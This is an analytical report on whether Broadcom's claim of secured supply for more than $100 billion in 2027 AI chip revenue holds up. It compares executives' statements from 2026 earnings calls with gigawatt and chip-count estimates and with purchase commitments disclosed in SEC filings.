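# Broadcom's claim to have secured supply for more than $100 billion of AI chips in 2027

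## What Broadcom sells and what it said about supply

Broadcom Inc., based in Palo Alto, California, designs semiconductors and sells software for corporate data centers. On 4 March 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the company saw a way to reach more than $100 billion of revenue from artificial-intelligence (AI) chips in 2027 and had already secured the supply it needed to make them. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year was about $20 billion. The wafers, memory and other parts for such chips were scarce when Tan spoke, and Broadcom makes very few of them. The claim therefore depends largely on what other companies have agreed to deliver. It also depends on whether Broadcom's customers will have the data-center space and power to run the chips.

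Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. Semiconductors made up 70% of this, and the rest came from software, including the VMware products that companies use to run their own servers. AI chips brought in $16.7 billion, more than half of the total and more than three times the figure a year earlier.

### Custom chips for six customers

An AI accelerator is a chip for running or training AI models. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, which Nvidia designs for the whole market. Broadcom develops each of its accelerators, which it calls XPUs, with a single customer and designs it around the models that customer runs. The longest-running example is Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). For the current generation, Google works with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, on one version, the TPU 8t, and with Broadcom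 on another, the TPU 8i. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reported Tan's sales argument that a chip tuned to one developer's workload will outperform any GPU at half the cost.

Accelerators working together must exchange data quickly, and Broadcom also sells the parts that connect them: switch chips (its Tomahawk line), signal processors and lasers for optical links. Companies that run Nvidia's GPUs buy these too. Networking made up almost 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter to early May 2026 and 27% in the next quarter. Tan expects it to settle at around 30%. Broadcom's "AI semiconductor revenue" combines XPUs and these networking chips. It excludes complete server racks, which would inflate the total with equipment that Broadcom does not make. When an analyst asked in June whether the figures included racks, Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips."

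Tan has named four of the six companies that buy XPUs. Google is the oldest customer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses TPUs, and Tan expects it to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began receiving its first custom accelerator, Jalapeño, in the summer of 2026. Meta's line is called MTIA. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* describes a partnership between Meta and Broadcom that extends through 2029. In March Tan forecast strong shipments to the two unnamed customers during 2026, more than doubling in 2027. By June he expected their shipments to begin late in 2026, which sounds like a later start.

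Having only six customers makes planning easier, and Tan has said he is glad to have so few. But if one of them changes its plans, the whole forecast can shift.

### What Broadcom buys and what it makes

Broadcom owns no factory that could produce an XPU's main silicon. Morningstar's company profile, *Broadcom Inc*, describes it as primarily a "fabless" designer, meaning one without fabrication plants. About 95% of Broadcom's wafers came from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to Medici List's summary of the company's annual report for fiscal 2025. Broadcom's own plants make lasers and radio filters for phones. Its capital spending is small relative to its revenue, at $532 million in a quarter in which it took in $29.6 billion.

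Broadcom buys the wafers, memory and packaging work and sells the customer a finished chip, an arrangement the trade calls "turnkey". Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) put Broadcom's turnkey markup at 15% to 20% and said that Google aims to avoid it by working with MediaTek. In return for the markup, Broadcom takes on the job of finding scarce components. On the September earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), chief financial officer Amie Thuener said that the growing memory content of XPUs was diluting Broadcom's gross margin, as one would expect when a company buys memory and resells it inside its own product.

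Many companies help turn silicon into a working data center. TSMC makes batches of processor chips on leading-edge wafers, which are silicon discs put through its newest manufacturing process. Memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor chips and memory stacks so closely that they work as one device, which sits on a substrate, a layered board that connects it to the circuit board below. Broadcom sells this packaged device. Server manufacturers then mount it in racks with networking, cooling and ordinary system memory. The customer can use the computing only once the racks are in a powered shell, which is a finished data-center building with its electricity connected.

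In the transcript of the September call, Tan was talking about the system memory in servers, which customers generally have to find for themselves. CRN's account of the call might leave a reader thinking that Broadcom supplies no memory at all, but Tan counted HBM, a different product, among the parts of Broadcom's own supply chain.

The other concerns when a sale takes place. According to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of a note from Broadcom's accounts, title to the majority of its products passes to the customer in Penang, Malaysia, and the goods are then shipped onward. If XPUs follow the same pattern, Broadcom can record revenue on a chip long before anyone switches it on. A late building would not undo that sale, but it might well delay the next one, since a customer with idle accelerators has little reason to accept more.

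Broadcom's "2027" is its fiscal year, which has already begun. Fiscal 2026 closed on 1 November 2026, and fiscal 2027 runs to the end of October 2027. Broadcom will report results for the final quarter of fiscal 2026 on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). Its AI revenue figures of $21.7 billion for that quarter and $58 billion for the full year are therefore still forecasts.

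### The March statement

Tan made two claims about supply on the March call, one about a dollar amount and one about a list of components. CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026) quotes both.

Tan said that Broadcom had "line of sight" to "AI revenue from chips, just chips, in excess of $100 billion in 2027," and added, "We have also secured the supply chain required to achieve this." "Line of sight" means that management can trace the revenue to customers and programs it knows about, which is a looser standard than signed orders. Three months earlier, Broadcom had put its backlog of AI orders for the following 18 months at $73 billion, so the March figure was well above what customers had formally ordered by then.

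Tan made the claim about components in a separate passage, on the six XPU customers. He said that Broadcom offered them multi-year supply agreements, and that its ability to assure supply of leading-edge wafers, HBM and substrates during a shortage made the partnerships durable. He then said, "we have fully secured capacity of these components for 2026 through 2028." Tan gave a revenue figure only for 2027. For 2028 he listed parts but no quantity, and the missing quantity caused confusion three months later. CRN's opening paragraphs put the sentence about components directly after the one about the $100 billion, as though Tan had spoken them together, which makes the $100 billion and the three-year horizon look like a single promise.

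Tan's list of the inputs he called fully secured also omits advanced packaging and everything that happens after the chip leaves Broadcom. He left packaging out again when he listed Broadcom's supply in September. It probably still falls under "the supply chain required to achieve this", since an XPU without packaging is not a product.

Tan was speaking to customers as well as shareholders. A company deciding whether to develop its next accelerator with Broadcom or a cheaper rival will want to know which of them can get wafers and memory in 2028. Assured supply is part of what Broadcom sells, so Tan had a commercial reason to describe it in strong terms. His description may still be accurate, but this incentive is a reason to look for confirmation from Broadcom's suppliers.

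Tan and Charlie Kawwas, the president of the semiconductor business, said Broadcom had secured the supply through early purchases, customers' forecasts that reach several years ahead, and investment alongside suppliers. In June Tan said customers were ordering so far in advance because they understood that wafers, memory and powered buildings all have long lead times, and that they ordered knowing the other pieces were not yet in place. Such early orders let Broadcom go to its own suppliers with a firmer plan than a chip company usually has. On investment, Kawwas said in September that Broadcom was more than tripling the capacity of its laser factories year on year, and Tan mentioned a substrate plant in Singapore that the company is building with partners.

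This account plausibly explains how a company with no leading-edge factory might get supply ahead of most other buyers, but it includes no supplier names, volumes or prices. Because the terms are not public, "secured" could mean anything from a binding contract with money paid in advance to an allocation that a supplier has agreed to hold.

### June: "working on 2028 and 2029"

Broadcom next reported on 3 June 2026. Tan repeated the figure of more than $100 billion and said it was for fiscal 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The distinction matters when sales are climbing, because fiscal 2027 ends two months before calendar 2027 and so leaves out what would probably be the calendar year's two strongest months. Tan said that if anything the business was running ahead of the forecast, but he did not raise it. Investors had hoped for more. The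 shares fell more than 14% the next day, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value as AI results fail* (2026).

Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked whether Broadcom could obtain more wafers and HBM if a customer wanted them, as some competitors seemed able to do by spending heavily. "Getting supply is not just about dropping money," Tan said, though he acknowledged that money works. He said Broadcom was very comfortable that it had secured supply of these types for its needs in 2026 and 2027, and was "working on 2028 and 2029 right now." When Arcuri followed up by asking whether Broadcom could go back to its suppliers for extra volume, Tan answered "by and large, yes," and said customers had been making additional requests for months.

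So in March capacity for 2028 was "fully secured", and in June Broadcom was working on it. Was that a retreat?

Taken literally, it was. Tan spoke of Broadcom's "needs", which covers the whole requirement and not just late additions, and he didn't repeat that 2028 was settled when he had an easy chance to. An investor who had relied on the March sentence would have had good reason to ask what had changed.

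The rest of the call supports a milder interpretation. Arcuri had asked about extra volume, and Broadcom's estimate of its 2028 needs was growing fast. Tan said that orders now gave the company a view into 2028, whereas three months earlier the view had ended with 2027. He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI alone wanted far more computing capacity than Broadcom had expected six months earlier. Customers placed over $30 billion of AI orders during the quarter, while Broadcom shipped $10.8 billion. Broadcom could therefore have reserved all the supply in its March plan for 2028 and still been short of what its June plan required.

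Broadcom's March claim about 2028 included no figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it had lost capacity, had overstated what it held, or needed more. The last is the most likely, because orders grew. If so, capacity that is "fully secured" for a given year is enough only for what the company planned to sell when the executive spoke. Tan was consistent about 2027, saying in both March and June that Broadcom had the supply.

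### September: $115 billion and $230 billion

On 2 September Tan replaced "more than $100 billion" with a forecast of about $115 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for fiscal 2027 and about $230 billion for fiscal 2028, each about double the year before. He said that Broadcom had secured the supply for both years. His statement closed the gap left by the June remarks, at least in words, and attached a revenue figure to the claim about 2028 for the first time. If both the June and September remarks were accurate, Broadcom reached important agreements with its suppliers over the summer.

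The 2027 figure requires less growth than it seems to. Four quarters at the $21.7 billion that Broadcom forecast for the end of fiscal 2026 would total almost $87 billion. The original $100 billion requires an average of $25 billion a quarter, about 15% above that forecast, and $115 billion requires nearly $29 billion, about a third above it. Broadcom's AI revenue had just grown by 54% in a single quarter. The company's results so far provide little evidence for judging the much larger jump to $230 billion the following year.

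Tan also implied that supply is the limit in 2027, saying, "Our demand actually exceeds this outlook, and we will work to improve supply." But when Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked about bottlenecks, Tan said that Broadcom could ship significantly more, and that he worried whether customers would be able to deploy the chips on time. Later in the call he said that land, power and buildings determine when capacity becomes available, and that wafers, substrates, HBM and system memory could each become the bottleneck at different times. These answers are compatible if the forecast accounts for several limits at once and includes a safety margin. Tan described it in roughly those terms, as a conservative figure that takes account of customers' building sites as well as Broadcom's suppliers.

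This changes what "secured" means. In March, Tan named a revenue figure and said that Broadcom had the supply to reach it. By September, he was setting the figure partly by how much supply Broadcom had, so the forecast would almost automatically match the secured supply. It still implies that Broadcom believes it can obtain about $115 billion worth of finished chips in fiscal 2027. It is weaker evidence that Broadcom has solved its shortages, and Tan did not claim that it had. He called substrates a key part of the company's supply bottlenecks, six months after listing them as fully secured through 2028, and said that the Singapore plant would start to help in fiscal 2027. If the secured substrates include that plant's output, some of the capacity did not yet exist when he spoke.

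Two sources report one line of the September call with opposite meanings. In StatementDog's transcript, Tan is confident that Broadcom "won't ship" $350 billion of AI semiconductors over the two years. CRN quotes him as saying "will ship", and only that version fits his argument. The sum for the two years is $345 billion, which he rounded up.

Broadcom made the claim of secured supply in spoken remarks. Its written release of the same day includes the forecast for the coming quarter, but not the figures for fiscal 2027 and 2028 or any statement that supply for them is in place. The risk factors in the release include Broadcom's dependence on contract manufacturing and a limited number of suppliers, and its ability to estimate customers' demand correctly. Such lists are standard and these items are not in themselves a sign of trouble, but they accurately describe the weak points of the turnkey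 model.

Since September the main news has been about demand. On 20 November Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026) reported that Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who surveys electronics suppliers, had found Google cutting its 2027 shipments of the Broadcom-designed TPU 8i series by about 1 million units, or roughly 20%, with most of the cut in the more expensive version. This is one analyst's survey, and even if it is right, Broadcom's total might not fall by the same amount, since Anthropic plans to take the same chip in 2027 and Tan had said that demand exceeded supply. The cut would test Tan's statement, however, because Broadcom would have to find another buyer for the capacity it had reserved. The December results may not show whether it has found one, because Thuener said in September that the company does not intend to update its figures for fiscal 2027 and 2028 every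 quarter.

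## How many chips and gigawatts the forecast implies

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026, it was $8.4 billion in the first quarter, $10.8 billion in the second and $16.7 billion in the third, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth.

From there, sales could reach the $115 billion forecast for fiscal 2027, an average of $28.8 billion a quarter, by growing steadily at just under 12% a quarter. Sales in the last quarter of that year would be about $34 billion. Broadcom's recent growth has been much faster, and even its forecast for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 implied 30%. But to reach $230 billion in fiscal 2028 from a $34 billion quarter, sales would have to grow about 23% a quarter. It would be odd for growth to slow so sharply for a year and then speed up again. More probably, fiscal 2027 will start slowly and end with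 a quarter well above $34 billion, or the $115 billion forecast is cautious. Tan said in June that shipments would be weighted to the second half of 2027, which supports the slow start.

XPUs accounted for most of the recent growth. Between the second and third quarters, XPU revenue nearly doubled, from about $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion. Networking revenue rose only slightly, from a little over $4 billion to about $4.5 billion, so its share of the total fell. In MarketBeat's transcript of the June call, Tan described networking's second-quarter share of almost 40% as a moment when the "stars align" and probably the ceiling. If networking settles at 27% to 30%, the fiscal 2027 forecast consists of roughly $80 billion to $84 billion of XPUs and $31 billion to $35 billion of networking chips.

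### Gigawatts by customer

Comparing the dollar forecast with what factories and power companies can deliver requires a physical unit. Broadcom and its customers measure AI hardware in gigawatts of compute. One gigawatt of compute is the amount of hardware that draws one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

On the March call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the customers' plans for 2027 and got eight or nine gigawatts, at about $20 billion of Broadcom revenue per gigawatt. Tan replied that the total was "close to 10." When Rasgon asked again in June, Tan said that Broadcom was planning to ship 10 gigawatts in 2027 and that nothing had changed. In September, Tan went through the plans customer by customer, and Rasgon totaled them at roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028, according to StatementDog's transcript.

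| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| OpenAI | first shipments | 1.3 | more than 5 |
| Meta | first shipments | 3 in total through 2028 | (included at left) |
| Google | no figure given | no figure given | no figure given |
| Two unnamed customers | no figure given | no figure given | no figure given |
| Rasgon's total | | about 10 | about 20 |

Anthropic and OpenAI account for more than 6 of the 10 gigawatts in 2027 and at least 15 of the 20 in 2028. Tan gave only a dollar figure for Google, "multi-tens of billions" a year. The two unnamed customers had placed $6 billion of purchase orders by June. The table's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI total a little over 22 gigawatts across the three years, consistent with the "more than 20 gigawatts" that Broadcom and its financial partners say they want to fund for those two companies by the end of 2028.

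Tan's figure for Anthropic in 2027 rose from about 3 gigawatts in March to 5 by September. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* gave roughly 3.5 gigawatts for the agreement that the companies announced in April. In June Tan described that agreement as covering 5 gigawatts "beginning in 2027", which would allow some of it to arrive later, but by September he expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 in 2027. The total for all customers stayed at about 10 gigawatts throughout, so it should not be treated as accurate to the nearest gigawatt. Either other customers' plans shrank by a similar amount, or the total was always a round number that left room for increases.

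### Why 10 gigawatts does not come to $200 billion

Ten gigawatts would bring Broadcom $200 billion at the $20 billion per gigawatt that Rasgon used in March, but the forecast is $115 billion. Rasgon divided the September forecasts by the gigawatts, got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt for both years, and asked Tan whether that was the right level.

Tan has given different answers about revenue per gigawatt. In June he said it was relatively stable, because newer chips cost more but draw more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. Later on the same call, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen pointed out that Tan had previously spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, which for 10 gigawatts implied far more than $100 billion. Tan replied that the figure would increase from one chip generation to the next, which would put the total even further above $100 billion. In September he took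 Rasgon's figure of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt as proof of his argument that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs. Near the end of that call, he told Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho that Broadcom's content was $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt and would stay in that range.

These last two answers can't both describe what Broadcom will earn on 10 gigawatts shipped in fiscal 2027.

One possible explanation is that the higher figures include complete racks and the forecast does not. Design Drifter's *Broadcom Reveals $21 Billion Mystery Customer* (2025), a blog post about Broadcom's December 2025 call, reported that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of racks containing Google's Ironwood TPUs. It linked the orders to a plan for 1 million TPUs and over 1 gigawatt of capacity in 2026. If the orders cover the whole plan, the racks cost close to $20 billion per gigawatt, and the chips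 alone would cost less. Including racks could explain the figure analysts were using in March. But it is a poor explanation of Tan's $20 billion to $30 billion in September, because he was describing Broadcom's own content three months after insisting that the company sold only chips.

Prices also differ between customers, as Buchalter noted, but 10 gigawatts would still come to $150 billion even if every customer paid $15 billion per gigawatt, the lowest price in Tan's earlier range. At $20 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts alone would come to $100 billion. That would leave $15 billion for Google's tens of billions, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts, Meta, the two unnamed customers and all the networking chips that Broadcom sells to users of Nvidia's GPUs. So either Anthropic pays far less than $20 billion per gigawatt, or much of its 5 gigawatts falls outside fiscal 2027.

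The remaining explanation is timing, which is the one Tan gave. He told Rasgon that the customers want 30 gigawatts over the two years, but that Broadcom had conservatively assumed "somewhat less" would be ready. The gap between fiscal and calendar years makes only a small difference, because calendar 2027 would bring in roughly $11 billion more than fiscal 2027 if sales grow smoothly between the forecasts. Delayed sites would have to account for most of the rest. The amount of missing hardware would depend on which revenue per gigawatt is correct.

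| Broadcom revenue per gigawatt | Gigawatts in the $115 billion for fiscal 2027 | Gigawatts in the $345 billion for fiscal 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | 10 | 30 |
| $15 billion | 7.7 | 23 |
| $20 billion | 5.8 | 17 |
| $30 billion | 3.8 | 11.5 |

"Somewhat less" than 30 is a fair description of 23 gigawatts but a stretch for 17. At $30 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom would be shipping well under half of what its customers have planned. The lower end of Tan's figures therefore fits his explanation best. A reasonable estimate is that the $115 billion represents 6 to 8 gigawatts of hardware, and that customers would take 10 if all their sites were ready.

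If so, the supply that Broadcom says it has secured for fiscal 2027 is enough for 6 to 8 gigawatts, but not necessarily for the 10 that Tan and the analysts kept discussing. CRN quoted Tan cautioning that the revenue forecast "doesn't necessarily mean all 30 gigawatts need to have been deployed within that period."

### From gigawatts to accelerators

The number of accelerators a gigawatt can power depends on how much each one draws, including its share of the power used by the surrounding servers and networking. Anthropic's plan for 1 million TPUs and over 1 gigawatt implies slightly more than 1 kilowatt per chip, or a little under 1 million chips per gigawatt. That estimate applies to Ironwood, the generation Broadcom was shipping in volume in 2026. Most of the 2027 chips will be newer and, according to Tan, will draw more power.

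Nvidia's chips offer a rough guide to the number of chips Broadcom's forecast implies. To estimate chip counts from data-center power, the research group Epoch AI divides a server's power among its accelerators and adds an allowance for other computing equipment. A worked example in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 1,000 watts for each A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020, and 1,500 watts for its successor, the H100. At 1,500 watts each, a gigawatt would power about 670,000 accelerators. If Broadcom's 2027 products use between 1,000 and 1,500 watts each, 6 to 8 gigawatts would power 4 million to 8 million of them, and the full 10 gigawatts would power 6.7 million to 10 million. Tan has not said whether his gigawatts include cooling and other building loads. If they do, the counts would be lower.

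Broadcom's revenue per chip can also be estimated from its shipments. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, an analysis by Josh You for Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Broadcom's XPU revenue in its third fiscal quarter was $12.2 billion, or about $15,200 per chip. The same calculation for the second quarter gives around $13,400. A rising price makes sense, since You also found that Broadcom was shifting to more powerful chips and that the total computing power it shipped had doubled.

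At $15,200 each, $80 billion to $84 billion of XPUs would be about 5.3 million to 5.5 million accelerators in fiscal 2027.

This check is weaker than it looks, mainly because price appears to be one of the inputs to Epoch AI's chip counts. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its chip-sales data describes modeling a range of possible TPU prices, and dividing revenue by a count made that way largely recovers the price Epoch AI assumed. The XPU revenue also includes OpenAI's Jalapeño, which began shipping that quarter, so the average TPU probably cost a little less than $15,200. The quarters You uses may also not match Broadcom's fiscal quarters.

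There is little other evidence on price. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, put TPUs at $10,500 to $15,000 in February. At $10,500, the fiscal 2027 forecast would cover up to 8 million accelerators. If the newer chips, which have more memory, average $20,000, it would cover about 4 million. The power-based estimate for 6 to 8 gigawatts gives the same range of 4 to 8 million, but both ranges are wide enough that some overlap was likely.

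The estimated chip price also makes it less likely that the forecast covers all 10 gigawatts. At 1,000 to 1,500 watts per chip, covering them would require an average XPU price of between $8,000 and about $12,500, well below the third-quarter estimate, and Tan expects prices to rise. Chips costing $15,200 would be consistent with 10 gigawatts if each accounted for about 1.85 kilowatts, which a new generation might conceivably draw. But revenue per gigawatt would then have fallen considerably since Ironwood, and Tan has said repeatedly that it is stable or rising.

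Counting units directly gives a total somewhere above 5 million chips, close to the revenue-based figure. In November, Ming-Chi Kuo reported a cut of about 1 million units, or 20%, to Google's TPU 8i series, which implies 2027 shipments of about 4 million, down from about 5 million. OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would add around 1 million Jalapeño chips, and Meta, the two unnamed customers and the last Ironwood shipments would add more.

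It is unclear whether Kuo's total includes the chips going to Anthropic. At Ironwood's power level, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would take nearly 5 million TPU 8i chips, more than the total for the whole series after the cut. At 1,500 watts per chip, they would take about 3.3 million, leaving some for Google. If Kuo counted only Google's own purchases, Broadcom's total for 2027 could be 8 million or more, and the average price would have to be much lower than in the third quarter.

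Forecasts for all TPUs are less useful here because MediaTek designs some of them. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reported a forecast of 8.8 million TPUs for 2027, compared with the 3.7 million that UBS expected for 2026, according to MEXC. Broadcom's share of the 8.8 million may also be shrinking. Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026) reported Kuo's finding that Google expects to take more of the MediaTek-designed TPU 8t in 2027, though it had not settled the details.

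The best estimate is probably 5 million to 6 million Broadcom accelerators in fiscal 2027, though anything from 4 million to 8 million is plausible. A total of 5.5 million would average about 1.4 million a quarter, compared with You's estimate of roughly 800,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2026. Demand for wafers and memory from Broadcom's suppliers is a little less uncertain than the chip count, because a more expensive accelerator usually contains more silicon and memory. Four million large chips could easily require as many wafers and memory stacks as 6 million smaller ones.

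## What Broadcom's accounts show about secured supply

Tan has never said what kind of agreement "secured" refers to. A chip company can reserve supply in several ways, which differ in how firmly they bind each side and in who loses money when plans change.

The weakest arrangement is a shared forecast. The buyer tells a supplier how many wafers or memory stacks it expects to need, often several years ahead, and the supplier considers this when planning its factories. Neither side owes the other anything. If the supplier runs short, it chooses which customers to favor, and if demand falls, the buyer sends a lower forecast.

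A purchase order is firmer because it sets a quantity, a price and a delivery date. Many orders still let the buyer cancel without penalty until production begins. A supplier will normally try to fill such an order, but it would be rash to build a factory based on that order alone.

A long-term agreement with minimum volumes usually requires the buyer to pay for the minimum even if it no longer wants the goods, which gives the supplier a reason to expand. The buyer gets a legal claim on the output, but that claim may be worth less than it seems during a shortage, because supply contracts commonly excuse failures outside the supplier's control, such as an earthquake, and cap the damages for late delivery. The price may also move with the market.

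A prepayment is cash the buyer pays before delivery, which the supplier typically credits against later shipments. The supplier can spend the money on new capacity and has a strong reason to put that customer first. If the supplier fails to deliver, the buyer may get a refund, but that doesn't replace the chips it needed. If the buyer's own demand collapses, it may have trouble recovering the cash.

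The strongest commitment a buyer can make is to pay for the supplier's equipment or build a plant with the supplier. This can create capacity that would not otherwise exist, and the buyer can reserve the output. It is slow, because someone has to install the machines and get them working well. If the buyer's plans change, it may also be left owning machines it cannot use.

Broadcom's published accounts don't reveal forecasts or most cancelable orders. They do contain information about the three stronger kinds of agreement.

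### Purchase commitments

Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 3 May, a quarterly report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists $128.1 billion of purchase commitments. The total was $54 million three months earlier, according to Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 1 February. At the end of fiscal 2025 it was $132 million, according to edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, a copy of the same note from the earlier accounts.

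| Fiscal year of the commitment | At 2 November 2025 | At 1 February 2026 | At 3 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (remainder) | $106 million | $28 million | $22 million |
| 2027 | $12 million | $12 million | $55.2 billion |
| 2028 | $10 million | $10 million | $72.9 billion |
| 2029 | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total | $132 million | $54 million | $128.1 billion |

This is the best public evidence for Tan's claim. Broadcom defines a purchase commitment as an unconditional, legally binding obligation to buy goods or services, "primarily inventory", that specifies a fixed or minimum quantity, the price terms and the approximate timing. So by May, Broadcom had made binding commitments for both 2027 and 2028, not just forecasts and cancelable orders.

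The total leaves out agreements that Broadcom can cancel without penalty and binding ones with a year or less to run. The second exclusion probably explains why the table shows almost nothing for 2026. In the six months after 3 May, Broadcom expected to sell more than $38 billion of AI chips, which would cost at least $12 billion to make, yet it listed only $22 million of commitments for that period. It must have been buying nearly all of its 2026 supply on shorter or cancelable terms, so a small number in this table doesn't prove a lack of supply.

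The February figures for 2027 and 2028 are harder to explain away. A binding order for wafers or memory to arrive in 2028 would have had well over a year to run, so it should have appeared in those figures. Broadcom had $10 million of such commitments for fiscal 2028 on 1 February, and on 4 March Tan said it had "fully secured" components through 2028.

Broadcom could have signed the contracts in the intervening month. But it filed the February report on 11 March, according to the financial data site OpenCapital, and the report's note on important events after the end of the quarter lists only a dividend that the board declared on 3 March. Accounting rules don't require a company to list every contract it signs in the ordinary course of business, so the omission is not conclusive. Still, it would be strange to list a routine dividend and leave out commitments worth more than six times Broadcom's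 annual AI revenue. In its next report, Broadcom used the same note to disclose a large financing arrangement.

Broadcom most likely had an understanding with its suppliers in early March and turned it into binding contracts by the start of May. Executives sometimes call supply secured once a supplier has agreed to hold it, and the later contracts suggest Tan had good reason to be confident. He may instead have described unfinished negotiations as finished, at a time when customers were choosing between Broadcom and its rivals. Either way, the accounts show a much firmer contractual basis for the claim in May than in March.

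Broadcom had already committed to buy $72.9 billion of goods and services for fiscal 2028 when Tan said in June that it was "working on 2028 and 2029". It was therefore probably adding to its supply rather than replacing lost supply.

### Comparing the commitments with the cost of production

One way to check whether $55.2 billion is enough for fiscal 2027 is to estimate what the chips in the forecast will cost to make.

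Excluding stock awards and the costs of past acquisitions, Broadcom's semiconductor business had a gross margin of 68% in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and just over 69% in the second. Broadcom did not give a separate semiconductor margin in its September release, but if software costs took their usual share of software revenue, the third-quarter margin was about 67%. At that margin, chips that sell for $115 billion cost Broadcom about $38 billion to produce.

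That is a minimum, because margins are falling as XPUs make up more of the total and memory gets more expensive. StatementDog's summary of the September call gives a company-wide margin forecast of 73% for the fourth quarter, down from 75%, which implies roughly 66% for semiconductors. The additional chips Broadcom is selling also seem less profitable than its average chip. Between the second and third quarters, semiconductor revenue rose by $5.8 billion, nearly all from XPUs, while the cost of producing the chips rose by an estimated $2.2 billion to $2.3 billion, so the margin on the added sales was around 61%.

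| Assumed gross margin on AI chips | Cost of $115 billion of sales (fiscal 2027) | Cost of $230 billion of sales (fiscal 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | $38 billion | $76 billion |
| 61% | $45 billion | $90 billion |
| 52% | $55 billion | $110 billion |
| Commitments at 3 May 2026 | $55.2 billion | $72.9 billion |

Broadcom's commitments for fiscal 2027 exceed the estimated cost unless the margin on AI chips drops to 52%, far below any margin the company has reported for its semiconductor business. For fiscal 2028, the commitments fall slightly short of the cost at a 67% margin and cover about four fifths of it at 61%. Broadcom made these commitments at least four months before it forecast $230 billion and has had time to sign more since.

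Broadcom's $55 billion of commitments for 2027 exceed the $38 billion cost of making the AI chips partly because they also cover other products. Broadcom sells about $4.2 billion of other semiconductors a quarter, which would cost some $5 billion to $6 billion a year to make at the same margin. It must also finish fiscal 2027 with enough stock for a much larger 2028, which could easily take another $5 billion. Adding both to the cost of the AI chips at margins of 61% to 67% gives a total of roughly $49 billion to $56 billion. The commitments fall within that range, although the production costs include wages and depreciation at Broadcom's own plants, which are not purchases from suppliers.

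The figures may also have a less reassuring explanation. Broadcom disclosed in the May report that on 8 June it had arranged for an investor to take over "certain agreements to purchase AI racks" containing accelerators it had designed, along with the leases to the customer that would use them. Broadcom did not say when those agreements began or whether the $128.1 billion includes them. If it does, some of the commitments were for finished equipment, not the wafers, memory and substrates Tan was talking about, and would have left Broadcom's books in June.

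The size of the rack agreements is not public, but Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion of the customer's lease payments, which gives a rough idea of the scale. Subtracting $29 billion from the total would leave $99 billion for everything else, or 74% to 87% of the estimated cost of two years' AI chips. That would still be a large amount of supply to have under contract so early. But if all the racks were due in fiscal 2027, only about $26 billion would remain for that year, well short of the $38 billion minimum. Broadcom would then have depended on shorter or cancelable orders for the rest, as it did in 2026.

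The description "primarily inventory" suggests that most of the total is not for racks bought for leasing, because a company would not usually count those as stock for sale. But Broadcom used the same words in November, when the total was $132 million, so it may not have chosen them with the new contracts in mind.

Even if the $128.1 billion contains no racks, it doesn't show whether Broadcom has the right mix of parts. Each accelerator needs wafers, memory, packaging and a substrate. A substrate costs much less than the silicon and memory on top of it, so Broadcom could have contracts for nearly the entire cost of its 2027 chips and still be unable to finish some of them for lack of substrates. Broadcom doesn't name the suppliers or divide the total by component, and it describes only its own obligation to buy. A contract with fixed quantities normally obliges the supplier to deliver them,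 but any penalties for failing to do so are not public.

### If customers want fewer chips

Unconditional commitments also make Broadcom's position riskier, because it has to pay for the parts even if customers want fewer chips. Its contracts with customers give it some protection. On 3 May Broadcom had $164.6 billion of firmly committed future revenue, including a long-term contract for custom accelerators signed that quarter. The figure was $27.5 billion the previous August, according to Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2025). Broadcom's purchases and sales both became much more binding within a year, and the largest purchase commitments appeared in the same quarter as the accelerator contract. Broadcom may well have limited its risk by waiting for its customer to sign before it signed with suppliers.

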